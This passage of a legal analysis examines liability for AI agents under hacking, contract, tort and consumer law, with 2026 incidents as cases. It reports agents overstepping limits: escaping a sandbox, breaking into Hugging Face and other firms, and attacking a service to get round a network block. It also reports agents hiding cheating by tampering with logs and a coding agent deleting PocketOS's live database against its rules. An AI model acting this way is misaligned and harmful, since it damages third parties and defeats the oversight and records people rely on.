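Suppose the user tells the Assistant to buy a particular camera whenever the price falls below $300, and the purchase happens through the browser on the user's laptop while the user is asleep. The user has still chosen the website and the task. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would probably still apply, because it did not depend on anyone watching the screen.

It applies less easily if the instruction is only "save me money" and the agent chooses the websites, decides what to buy and keeps going for months. The user would hardly be directing each visit. A court might then look more closely at the developer's control, the question Smith left open.

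The hardest case is an agent that does something nobody wanted, such as logging into a stranger's account to use a discount. The CFAA requires intentional access, but the user didn't intend this and the developer probably didn't either. At the June hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. If the agent is only a tool, its "intent" cannot count, so a break-in that no person intended may not violate the CFAA. The 2026 intrusions by AI laboratories' agents make this a practical problem.

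### What website owners can still do

Breach of contract is the most obvious alternative to a CFAA claim. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. But Amazon's terms on agents address its users. To sue Perplexity for breaking them, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had agreed to them too.

LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ shows that a contract can help a website owner even when the CFAA does not. After hiQ succeeded on the CFAA, the trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data and using fake profiles. The case ended in December 2022 with an agreed judgment against hiQ for $500,000 and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026).

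If Perplexity never agreed to the terms, Amazon could accuse it of interfering with Amazon's contracts by encouraging customers to break them. Amazon's letters would help prove that Perplexity knew about the terms. Amazon would find it harder to prove loss because it still made the sales, although it might try to claim lost advertising income.

Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, and courts have applied it to servers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that the owner must show that the interference damaged the computer system or made it work less well. An agent that opens a few pages to buy batteries does no such harm, but millions of agents checking prices every minute might.

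The law firm WSGR identifies another possible claim, under the federal ban on bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works. That claim might fit the alleged disguise, but Amazon would have to show that its block protected copyrighted material and not just its preferred way of shopping. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, notes that Ticketmaster won on several legal theories in 2007 against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy up tickets. RMG apparently also helped its customers avoid Ticketmaster's blocks, so the case could be useful to Amazon.

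Website owners can also act without going to court. They can detect and block agents, or close the accounts of customers who use them. Some owners instead let agents in on agreed terms. In December 2025, Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, introduced a system that lets agents find products and pay for them.

### What users risk

The Ninth Circuit held that the user is the one accessing Amazon, which protected Perplexity but left its customers more exposed to lawsuits. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue those customers under the CFAA instead.

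A hacking claim against an ordinary shopper would probably fail. The shopper has a valid account, and *Van Buren* suggests that using permitted access in a forbidden way is not hacking. The Ninth Circuit also thought Congress probably did not want to make Comet users criminals. In addition, one person's shopping would rarely cause $5,000 of loss. The risk would be greater for someone who used an agent to get back in after Amazon had closed their account.

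A contract claim against users is more plausible, because they have accepted Amazon's terms. The damages would usually be too small to justify a lawsuit, so Amazon would more likely close the user's account. Wu found no sign in the court record that Amazon had closed any customer's account for using the Assistant. Suing Perplexity may have been better for business than punishing customers who were making purchases.

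Users may also find it harder to blame the developer when something goes wrong. If the agent is the user's tool when it visits an online shop, the shop will argue that it is still the user's tool when it orders the wrong thing. American contract law already treats ordering software in much the same way. The Ninth Circuit's ruling interprets only two hacking statutes and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws.

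## What have authorities done when agents acted beyond their instructions?

Customers sent the Comet Assistant to Amazon, but in 2026, agents that AI companies were testing entered other organisations' computers without any person having chosen those targets. Investigations and lawsuits followed, but it appears that by early December no prosecutor had charged anyone and no court had decided who was liable.

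### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models, data and code. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. It did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents had done it.

OpenAI had been measuring how well two of its models could hack. According to its technical report on the incident, it gave the agents exercises in finding and exploiting security flaws. To see their full abilities, it switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. It ran the tests in a "sandbox", an environment meant to keep the agents off the public internet.

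The agents escaped their sandbox through a flaw in a software service inside OpenAI's network. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their exercises, and broke into its systems using login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained administrator-level control over part of those systems and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI had not told them to leave the sandbox or access Hugging Face's systems, and it describes their actions as unintended.

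Chris Painter is president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and examined the incident. He told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in the intrusion, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). The agents also got into a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud company, and a user's account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

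OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using the software service to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. It took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet the next day.

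### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that by early August Anthropic had disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) argues that the models reasonably assumed that everything they found was part of the exercise. Anthropic's September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, instead found that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt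 at concealment in these four cases.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents, both during tests. CNN reported Meta's incident in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Why hacking law fits badly

The CFAA, the main federal hacking law, requires intentional access. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, illustrated the difficulty of applying this requirement to AI agents. He suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the OpenAI incident. He said the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026).

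An employee who did what the agents did would have known that Hugging Face had not given permission. But a prosecutor cannot charge the agents, and the Ninth Circuit held in *Amazon v. Perplexity* that software cannot be the "whoever" that accesses a computer. A company can commit a crime through its employees, but usually only if at least one of them had the required intent. No employee of OpenAI picked Hugging Face or asked for a break-in.

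Justice Department policy adds to the problem by requiring prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI says it did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, a week after it ended. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under current law.

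Anthropic's tests did involve telling models to attack something, but the staff who set them up believed the targets were simulated. Someone who means to break into a mock-up that their own company built does not intend to enter a stranger's computer without permission.

### The Morris worm

Critics of this view point to the first famous prosecution under the CFAA. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers. He apparently wanted it to spread quietly, but it copied itself far more often than he expected, and machines across the early internet crashed or became extremely slow. A jury convicted him. Morris argued on appeal that the government should have had to prove he intended the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the government only had to prove he intended the unauthorised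 access.

Like OpenAI, Morris lost control of his software and did not choose each computer it entered. But he had designed the worm to enter computers he had no permission to use, so he intended unauthorised access even if he could not have listed the victims. OpenAI had built a sandbox to prevent such access. The sandbox was inadequate, which is evidence of carelessness, but it is hard to say that OpenAI intended the access it was trying to prevent.

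Techdirt says another difference is that the agents did much less damage than the worm. It also quotes TechCrunch's suggestion that prosecutors might have been more willing to bring charges if the agents had come from a Chinese company.

### Should recklessness be enough?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, takes a stricter view. He told Johnson that only the first company could plausibly claim it didn't know what its agents might do. After several incidents, he argued, a company that lets another happen is acting at least knowingly.

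The argument is fair as a matter of blame. OpenAI had even less excuse than Kajunju's first company, because it had watched its agents take over one of its own systems days before they escaped. But the wording of the CFAA weighs against his argument. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the Act's main ban on unauthorised access, to exclude people who had accessed the wrong computer by mistake. Knowing that agents sometimes escape is also different from knowing that a particular test will end with a break-in at Hugging Face.

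The Act punishes people who recklessly damage a computer, but only if they accessed it intentionally. It also bars victims from using it to sue over negligently designed software. Congress could create an offence of recklessly releasing an agent that breaks into computers, but it would have to word the offence carefully to avoid criminalising a security researcher whose scanning program strays onto the wrong network.

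California's computer crime statute, which Amazon also used against Perplexity, requires only that the defendant acted knowingly. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI under this statute in San Francisco on 29 September. LASST is seeking an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission, but is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

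LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which bars a developer from arguing in defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Even with that defence removed, LASST has to show that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. It may also have to defend its right to sue, because the computer crime statute gives that right to the owner or lessee of the computer, and the computers belonged to Hugging Face.

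### Ferguson on "anthropomorphizing"

Consumer protection law does not require the FTC to prove intent. Speaking about AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he held the job, according to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026). Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

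He also claimed that when AI companies had said a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. An audit trail is a record of the instructions a system received and the steps it took.

Zweifel-Keegan thinks these remarks create an informal federal standard, under which businesses need permanent records of who authorised an agent's task and what limits they set. Keeping such records may be good advice, but Brinsa is right that none of this is law. Ferguson described how he would like to enforce the FTC Act, and no court has considered his view.

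### Do the companies' accounts support him?

Anthropic's incidents fit Ferguson's claim fairly well. The models attacked as staff had instructed, and the staff's error was connecting the models to real systems. Anthropic still thought the models should have recognised that the systems were real.

The claim fits OpenAI's account less well. The agents were pursuing OpenAI's goal of solving the exercises, but they reached it by leaving an environment OpenAI had built to contain them and taking answers they were supposed to work out. Painter testified that they had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. If agents can tamper with the records, an audit trail may not show what they did.

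An earlier episode in OpenAI's report is even harder for Ferguson to explain, because nobody had asked the agent involved to hack anything. On 8 May, during training, the agent received a spreadsheet to complete. The task depended on online documents that it could not open because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. The agent tried to get around the block by attacking a software service, but failed.

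Businesses that use agents have had similar trouble. In late April, a coding agent was working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies and, according to Brinsa, had given the agent explicit safety rules. The agent ran into a login problem, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's live database and backups, all in about nine seconds. The agent broke its rules, but it was able to delete the data because people had left the key where the agent could find it and the cloud platform did not ask for confirmation.

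Ferguson's claim is roughly true of the agents' goals but often false of their methods. If it were literally true, the criminal cases would be easy, because some employee would have ordered the intrusions. But his conclusion about responsibility does not depend on the claim. People at OpenAI switched off safeguards, decided on 27 June not to stop a test, and restarted testing on 7 July, and a regulator can judge those decisions whether or not the agents obeyed. Ferguson made a more defensible point at the same event when he suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in security tests that end in real hacks.

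### The FTC investigation

On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) reports that the investigation began earlier in the year. A senior official said Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and the Hugging Face intrusion made the matter more urgent.

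The FTC planned to demand documents and compel executives to testify, including at METR, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. METR does not sell AI models to consumers, but OpenAI and Anthropic have used it to investigate their incidents, so the FTC may be more interested in what METR knows than in any wrongdoing by METR. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have published findings or accused any of the three organizations of breaking the law.

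Section 5 gives the FTC two ways to bring a case. One is to argue that weak controls on agents are unfair, even if the company had promised nothing. A federal appeals court accepted a similar theory in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a case about a hotel group whose poor security let hackers steal guests' card details. But Wyndham had exposed its own customers. OpenAI reports that its customers lost no data, so the FTC would have to show substantial injury to Hugging Face and its users.

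Ferguson also suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could reach AI developers. That theory looks weak for the July events, since OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents a day after detecting the suspicious activity. It might apply better to May, when agents in other training runs had already used Hugging Face users' exposed login details. An internal team noticed some unauthorised internet access around the same time, and much would depend on what that team knew.

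### Broken safety promises

The FTC's other option is to allege deception. On 29 September, the day before news of the investigation, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC could enforce those commitments.

The commitments are not law, but a company that tells the public it is keeping them makes a factual claim about itself. The FTC has used this reasoning before, in cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States.

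How well this works depends on how specific the promise is. In early December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Suppose one of them tells business customers in January that an independent auditor reviews its safety controls, but it has not hired one. The FTC could easily prove the claim false, and the claim would matter to a business about to connect an agent to its own network.

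A commitment to follow "best practices" would be much harder to enforce, because reasonable people disagree about what those are. A company that sincerely promised to appoint an auditor and then missed the deadline would also have a decent defence, unless it had told customers that the auditor was already in place.

### The states

State attorneys general moved faster than the FTC. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had violated the state's consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Some of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October also made accusations against it about computer crimes by AI agents.

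Delaware has also served an investigative subpoena, as Baker reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). A year earlier, its Department of Justice had approved OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. OpenAI made commitments about safety oversight to get that approval, so Delaware can ask whether the company kept them even if it cannot show that OpenAI misled a consumer.

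California took the strongest action. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI", as Stanciuc reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). That objection is understandable, since other developers' agents have also broken into outside systems, but it is a weak legal defence because defendants cannot normally escape liability by showing that others did the same thing.

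These cases contain only allegations so far, with no rulings. OpenAI's technical report will probably be important evidence in all of them, because it records the warnings and how staff responded. That prospect gives other developers a reason to publish less after their own incidents.

### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration prefers liability to regulation. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Ferguson agrees that regulators should try existing law first, and he warned against letting the biggest AI companies tell the government how they would like to be regulated.

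Some evidence suggests that companies take the threat of liability seriously. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that AI agents raise significant and unpredictable legal risks. A developer that expects to pay when its agents break into computer systems has a reason to build a better sandbox, and it knows more about how to do that than a legislator does.

But the approach only works if somebody can win a case. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something for which a person would face prosecution, and that existing law might leave nobody liable. Ohm was less pessimistic. He told senators that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might all apply. But he expected years of confusing rulings, and he wanted Congress to impose strict liability where agents kill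 or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

Victims also have to know whom to sue and be willing to do it. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it because OpenAI told it. Anthropic discovered its incidents only when it went back and looked. Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that companies may never report many such incidents. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new group that oversees its AI policy, told developers on 9 October to report incidents and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate delay, but the warning did not create a legal duty to report.

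No organisation whose systems the agents entered appears to have sued a developer. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, instead praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A company in that position may prefer a quick repair and a good relationship with a powerful company in its industry. The people whose data it holds might want to sue, but they would need to show that they had lost something.

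Some members of Congress want to change the law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told the hearing that companies that cause damage have "got to make it right". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes this position as at odds with the White House and much of his party. He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Neither proposal appears to have become law.

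## Which legal theories still work as systems need less human direction?

Courts may have to decide disputes over AI agents before Congress passes any new law, and scholars disagree about which theory of liability courts should use. A coding agent's deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 is a useful test for each theory because the agent broke its written rules and several companies contributed to a loss that none of them intended.

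### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder described the incident the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, soon gave its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

On Friday 24 April, PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing, but it found an access token that let it delete a storage volume at Railway that held the live database.

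PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could delete data. Abdelwahab accepts that the token had "more access than the work required" and that Railway had not made the narrower options obvious. Someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion was immediate through Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands, which the agent used.

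On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, so the lasting loss was mainly disrupted business and staff time. Crane consulted lawyers, but no lawsuit appears to have followed by early December.

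| Company | Role | What a claimant could point to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developed the model | The model took an irreversible step without checking what it would delete |
| Cursor | Built the coding tool around the model | The tool's safeguards did not stop the command |
| Railway | Stored the data | The token was too powerful and the API had no delay |
| PocketOS | Deployed the agent | It left the token in a file and had no recent separate backup |

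Crane also published the agent's "confession" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Like the supposed admission by Google's AI in Starbuck's case, this is weak evidence of why a system acted as it did. But Railway's account confirms the command itself.

### The deployer as employer

If a victim proves that an employee wrongfully harmed them in the course of the job, the employer has to pay, even if it was careful. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue for a similar rule for AI agents, which they regard as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, they argue, a company could escape liability for dangerous medical advice by replacing its doctors with software. They accept that their rule would make some uses of AI unprofitable.

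Written safety rules would not necessarily protect the deployer. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers in writing not to race or obstruct other buses. One driver did so anyway and overturned a rival's bus. The company was held liable because he had been doing his job, though in a forbidden way. PocketOS's agent was likewise carrying out its assigned task when it deleted the volume, so under this theory the rental companies would have a good argument against PocketOS. But the theory would not help PocketOS itself, because an employer normally bears the loss when its own worker destroys its files.

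The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* is an obstacle to this theory because it treats a program as its user's tool, not as a legal agent. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that principals and agents must both be persons, able to hold rights and owe duties. Powell argues that the *Restatement*'s drafters had simple automated programs in mind, and that the law should recognise a system as a person if it can respond to events nobody anticipated. However, a system that meets this test could still have no money to compensate a victim.

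The choice between "employee" and "tool" matters most when the deployer has been careful. A person who injures someone with a tool is usually liable only if they were careless, whereas an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer was careful. Schneier and Sanders's rule would therefore extend liability for accidents, but it would change less in contract law, where software's actions can already bind the business using it.

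Autonomy also creates a problem for the employer theory. Employers are liable partly because they have the right to control how employees work, while people who hire independent contractors usually aren't liable for the contractors' mistakes. If courts applied that distinction literally, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI agents less. Kolt quotes a warning that operators could escape liability by "failing to control the AI programs they operate".

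Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to pay for it. In the PocketOS case, those questions point to Railway and Cursor more than to a small business that could not redesign either product. Desai and Riedl also think that applying agency law directly to software is a mistake. They would rely partly on APIs to limit what agents can do. The case supports their emphasis on technical limits, but also shows that an API offers little protection if it accepts a destructive command from anyone with a valid token.

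### Objective standards for the people behind the system

Many legal rules depend on what a defendant knew or intended, but current AI systems have no intentions in the human sense. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, therefore propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts would then judge the people and companies behind the program by an objective standard, usually reasonable care. A claimant would have to prove that those people or companies failed to reduce a foreseeable risk, but not what anyone knew or intended.

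They argue that the law considers people's state of mind partly to protect human freedom. For example, public figures have to prove actual malice in defamation cases because people might otherwise be afraid to speak. A program has no such fear, but its developer does, and may make the program refuse useful questions. Courts have not adopted the proposal for defamation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the Georgia judge still required a public figure to prove actual malice on OpenAI's part.

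The proposal is easier to apply to PocketOS. Nobody would have to ask whether the agent "knew" that the volume held live data, because destroying data is the foreseeable result of a delete command. A careful engineer would have checked first. It is harder to decide which company should have made sure that the agent checked.

Ayres and Balkin would make each company responsible for the risks it could reduce in its role, whether that is training a model, adapting it or offering it to users. People who use AI would also have to take care, so being a victim would not by itself exempt PocketOS from scrutiny.

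The standard could also vary with the agent's purpose. Agency law holds specialists to a higher standard, and Kolt notes that a similar rule would make the standard higher for agents built for one field than for general ones. Cursor's coding agent might then have to meet the standard of a competent software engineer. Kolt worries that this could discourage the richest developers from building specialised agents, leaving the work to companies with fewer resources for safety.

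Objective standards can't solve every problem of intent. The federal hacking law, for example, makes intentional access an element of a crime, so a judge can't accept carelessness instead. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose that courts weigh several factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule, without making the system a legal person.

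### Negligence and foreseeability

Under negligence law, a careless defendant pays for the harm, and several defendants can share liability. The claimant must show a duty of care and causation, and usually has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. Weil, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, thinks identifying one will often be extremely difficult with advanced AI, because courts don't treat a decision not to build the system as a reasonable precaution.

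The claim against Railway is unusually strong on this point. Railway had already built a 48-hour delay into volume deletions on its website. A week after the incident, its changelog entry of 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), announced the same delay for the API. According to its documentation, Railway has also blocked AI agents from running one of its file-deletion commands. These changes suggest that a safer design was practical, although courts often don't admit later improvements as proof of negligence.

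Railway also had some warning, because another customer had lost a volume on 13 April and asked for help on Railway's forum, in *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. In its defence, Railway could cite that documentation and point out that its API carried out a valid command sent with a token that PocketOS had left in a file. But Railway was promoting its platform for use with AI agents, so it had reason to expect them to send commands their users hadn't approved.

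The claim against Cursor depends on what its safeguards were supposed to do. Crane quotes documentation advertising "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from damaging live systems. He also cites a Cursor employee's December 2025 admission of a "critical bug" in a mode meant to restrict what agents could do. The admission helps to show that Cursor knew its agents could exceed their limits, but it is weaker evidence about this incident because Crane does not say that PocketOS was using that mode.

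A claim against Anthropic would be harder to win, because the claimant would need to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently in training the model, and that doing so would probably have prevented this deletion. Evidence that the model was too ready to take irreversible steps might be enough, but one bad decision does not establish that.

Foreseeability is the part of negligence law that autonomous systems challenge most. Kolt doubts that the usual requirement suits agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable, but courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one in and was burned in an explosion that nobody could have expected. He still won, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving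 the lamps there. Likewise, Cursor did not need to foresee a search for a domain token to foresee that a coding agent might delete valuable data.

Each publicised incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Monroy suggests in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as evidence of poor safeguards. But even reasonable care may not eliminate the risk, as Hawthorne notes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. A victim cannot recover damages in negligence for an accident that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

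### When the loss is only money

PocketOS would face the same obstacle as the user whose agent bought the wrong tickets, because many states do not let one party to a contract sue the other in negligence for purely financial losses. The rental companies had no contract with Railway, Cursor or Anthropic, but a similar rule often bars negligence claims for such losses even when there is no contract.

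California allows some exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), an airport restaurant could sue a contractor whose renovation delays had cost it business, even though the county had hired the contractor. But in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses could not recover profits they lost when a gas leak drove residents away. If California law applied, the rental companies would compare themselves to the restaurant, because their daily work depended on data that PocketOS stored with Railway. Railway would reply that it had no special relationship with its customers' customers.

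Product liability has a similar limit. As with the companion chatbots, a claimant would have to show that the software was a product and that a defect in it caused the harm. The manufacturer would then have to pay, possibly along with the maker of a defective component and other sellers. But in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable in tort when a defective product damages only itself and causes financial loss. Many states follow this rule. PocketOS could argue that its database was separate property, but courts disagree about whether electronic data counts. Europe's revised directive covers lost data, but not data used for professional purposes.

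If a coding agent injured a patient by deleting a hospital's medication records, the patient could claim for a physical injury and would not face the limits on recovering purely financial loss. The patient would still have to prove a defect and causation.

### How a jury divided fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida car crash shows how a jury can divide responsibility between a person and a partly automated system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. While he was bending down to look for a phone he had dropped, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

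The claimants argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, or $42.6 million together. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, more than four-fifths of the roughly $243 million Tesla owes.

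Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked the court to overturn the verdict, objecting to a duty to install features that are not standard in cars, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict reversed, or at least the punitive award cut to three times compensatory damages. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's $42.6 million share of compensatory damages, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

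The verdict suggests that a human's serious mistake does not necessarily excuse the company whose system was helping. The 33% share reflects one jury's view of this driver and this company, so it doesn't set a rule for other cases, and an appeals court may still set it aside. If the same car had been driving itself with nobody responsible for watching the road, there would have been no negligent driver to take the other 67%. The manufacturer would be the obvious party to hold responsible, but the victims would still need a legal theory that made it liable.

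Dividing fault can also leave victims without full compensation. Under Florida's rules, Tesla has to pay only its own percentage of the compensatory damages. Suppose a jury valued the rental companies' losses at $100,000 and assigned 40% of the fault to PocketOS and 20% each to Railway, Cursor and Anthropic. If PocketOS went bankrupt, the rental companies might recover only $60,000 under such a rule. Some other states let a victim collect the full amount from one responsible company, which must then try to recover the others' shares. That rule is much better for victims when many companies build and run a system together.

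### Dynamite, tigers and frontier models

Under strict liability, a claimant would not have to prove that a company was careless. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. People who do either must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. Under the usual test, the activity must be uncommon and carry a serious, foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone involved is careful. The claimant must also show that this risk caused the harm.

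Greater autonomy strengthens the case for strict liability, because a system that nobody can reliably control is more like a tiger, whose owner is liable for injuries even without negligence. But the case could weaken as agents spread, since the test excludes common activities. Driving kills many people, yet drivers are usually liable only for negligence. PocketOS's claim would fail both because coding agents are widely used and because nobody suffered physical harm.

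Weil is mainly concerned with much larger accidents. Suppose an AI project has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer has only $50 billion, its expected payment is at most $50 million. Even under strict liability, it would have too little reason to spend money on safety.

Weil would therefore let courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that involve the same kind of danger, so that developers pay for the risk before a disaster. Current law generally allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that has not happened, so legislation would probably be needed. Weil also suggests requiring developers to buy insurance, because an insurer might refuse to cover a reckless project.

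In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, proposed a narrower law in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. The law would make frontier developers strictly liable when they cause catastrophic harm, but it would not cover smaller losses such as a weekend of lost car bookings.

Critics of strict liability object that the law would then treat the same injury differently depending on whether AI caused it. Others think liability of any kind is not enough. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that governments or independent experts urgently need the power to investigate and reduce the risks of frontier AI in advance. That argument is strongest for disasters that would bankrupt the developer, because no court could then make the developer pay the full cost.

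### What the contracts leave

In practice, the parties' contracts may matter more than any of these theories. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* lists contractual allocation among the main frameworks that courts are likely to apply to AI agents. TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, published data in 2025 showing that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability.

If a coding tool's terms limited liability to the last year's fees, as in the ticket example, PocketOS might recover only a small part of its loss, however strong its evidence. A similar clause in PocketOS's own terms could limit what the rental companies recover from it. Each company could then pass part of the loss to its customers, and the smallest businesses could bear most of it.

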